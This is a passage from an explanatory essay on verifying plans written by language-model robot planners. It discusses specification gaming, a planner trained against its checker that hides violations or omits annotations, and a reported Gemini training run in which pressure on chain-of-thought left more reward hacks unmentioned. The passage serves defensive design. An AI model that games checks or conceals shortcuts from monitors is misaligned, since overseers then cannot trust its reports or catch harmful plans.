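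In five simulated factory missions among walking pedestrians, the robot collided once, when it could not find an acceptable new plan in time in the densest crowd. In two of the other missions it came within 40 centimetres of someone, closer than the learned limit, presumably because pedestrians moved after the check. Nukapotula and colleagues state that the guarantees hold only relative to the learned constraint. On the physical robot, a simpler distance monitor triggered replanning.

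### Violation rates and individual plans

A lower violation rate does not guarantee that any given plan will satisfy its constraint. If one plan in 119 breaks its constraint, a robot that carries out 1,000 plans will carry out about eight that do, and nobody will know in advance which ones. The rate may also be quite different in homes unlike those tested.

A run-time check would stop all eight plans, in a familiar or new home. Its guarantee applies to each plan separately, provided that the verifier works correctly, the constraint expresses what its author meant, and the formal model matches the room. The measured violation rate depends on the same assumptions, because the verifier is used to count the violations. If the constraint omits a danger, neither the rate nor the check will reveal it.

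This is a strong reason to keep the final check after training. Training is still useful, because a checker attached to a poor planner rejects nearly every plan, as happened with the untrained Llama-8B.

### Passing the check without serving its purpose

Training against a check may make the check less informative. In one of Xu and colleagues' household problems, a robot must put salmon in the refrigerator, and it must open the refrigerator before picking up the salmon. Suppose this rule is meant to keep the robot from opening a door with its hands full. A plan that opens the refrigerator, closes it, picks up the salmon and opens the refrigerator again satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. An ordinary planner might produce this plan by accident. Training a planner on the verifier's scores would not discourage the plan, because it scores the same as a sensible one.

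In an invented example, an untrained planner writes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. The checker detects and blocks 90 of these, so the robot carries out ten harmful plans. Engineers then train the planner against the same checker until the checker detects no violations. If training makes 60 of the 90 detectable plans harmless but leaves the other 30 harmful in ways the checker misses, the robot carries out 40 harmful plans. If training makes all 90 harmless, the robot still carries out ten. The measured violation rate falls from 9 per cent to zero in both cases, so engineers cannot tell from it whether training increased the number of harmful plans carried out.

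The risk is probably greatest when the planner writes its own annotations. Suppose engineers train Ethan's planner to produce plans with few serious labels. When the aircraft's brakes fail, the planner can earn the same reward by finding a route that endangers nobody or by omitting the label "collision with people" from the right turn. Omitting the label is usually easier, and Ethan would then turn right.

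### Hidden shortcuts in a Gemini training run

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a second language model could detect reward hacking very effectively by reading this reasoning. In reward hacking, a model takes a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

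| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the first line would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. But if the second line fairly measures the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned.

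An annotation resembles this written reasoning, since both are a planner's own account of what is wrong with its plan. Training on the account can change it without improving the plan. But the evidence is indirect and comes from one small run. The Gemini model was not writing plans for a checker, and its reasoning was free text, whereas an annotation comes from a fixed list and another program can often test it against the plan.

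OpenAI did something similar by accident, and it seems to have been less harmful. The company discovered that the programs grading some of its recent models had been able to read the models' reasoning, and presented evidence that the reasoning remained useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning to the reward process and went unnoticed across three models. So the damage is not inevitable, but engineers may expose a signal to training without knowing it.

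SLoSa is less vulnerable than a planner that annotates its own plans, because its verifier works out the effects of each action without relying on the model's description of them. The model's output therefore cannot mask a violation of the formal rule, though the model can still exploit a poor rule. VASO is more vulnerable, since a language model writes the code that labels the plans and may rewrite that code after a failure.

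### Keeping one check out of training

Engineers can guard against a planner that learns to pass its verifier without becoming safer by keeping a second check whose verdicts must not feed back into training. The second check needs its own rules and, if possible, its own evidence. For example, if the training verifier reads the plan as a list of symbols, the second check could simulate the robot's movements, as the Bristol robots did. If violations decrease on the first check but not on the second, the planner has probably learned only to pass the first.

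Checking plans with a verifier separate from the one used in training takes more work than running the same program twice. Someone has to write and maintain a second set of rules, and both sets may omit the same danger. The separate verifier will also find the failures that would be most useful for training, but engineers have to avoid training on them or they will need new test cases. Adjusting the planner by hand until it passes has a similar effect to training on those failures, but more slowly.

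Repair loops cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a planner that receives the reason for each rejection can keep trying until something passes. If a check misses one harmful plan in twenty and the misses are independent, a planner that submits three harmful plans has a 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Engineers can let the planner repair its plan against the training verifier any number of times, then submit the result to the separate check once. If that check rejects the plan, the robot has to ask a person or give up the task, so it will complete fewer tasks than a robot that can keep trying.
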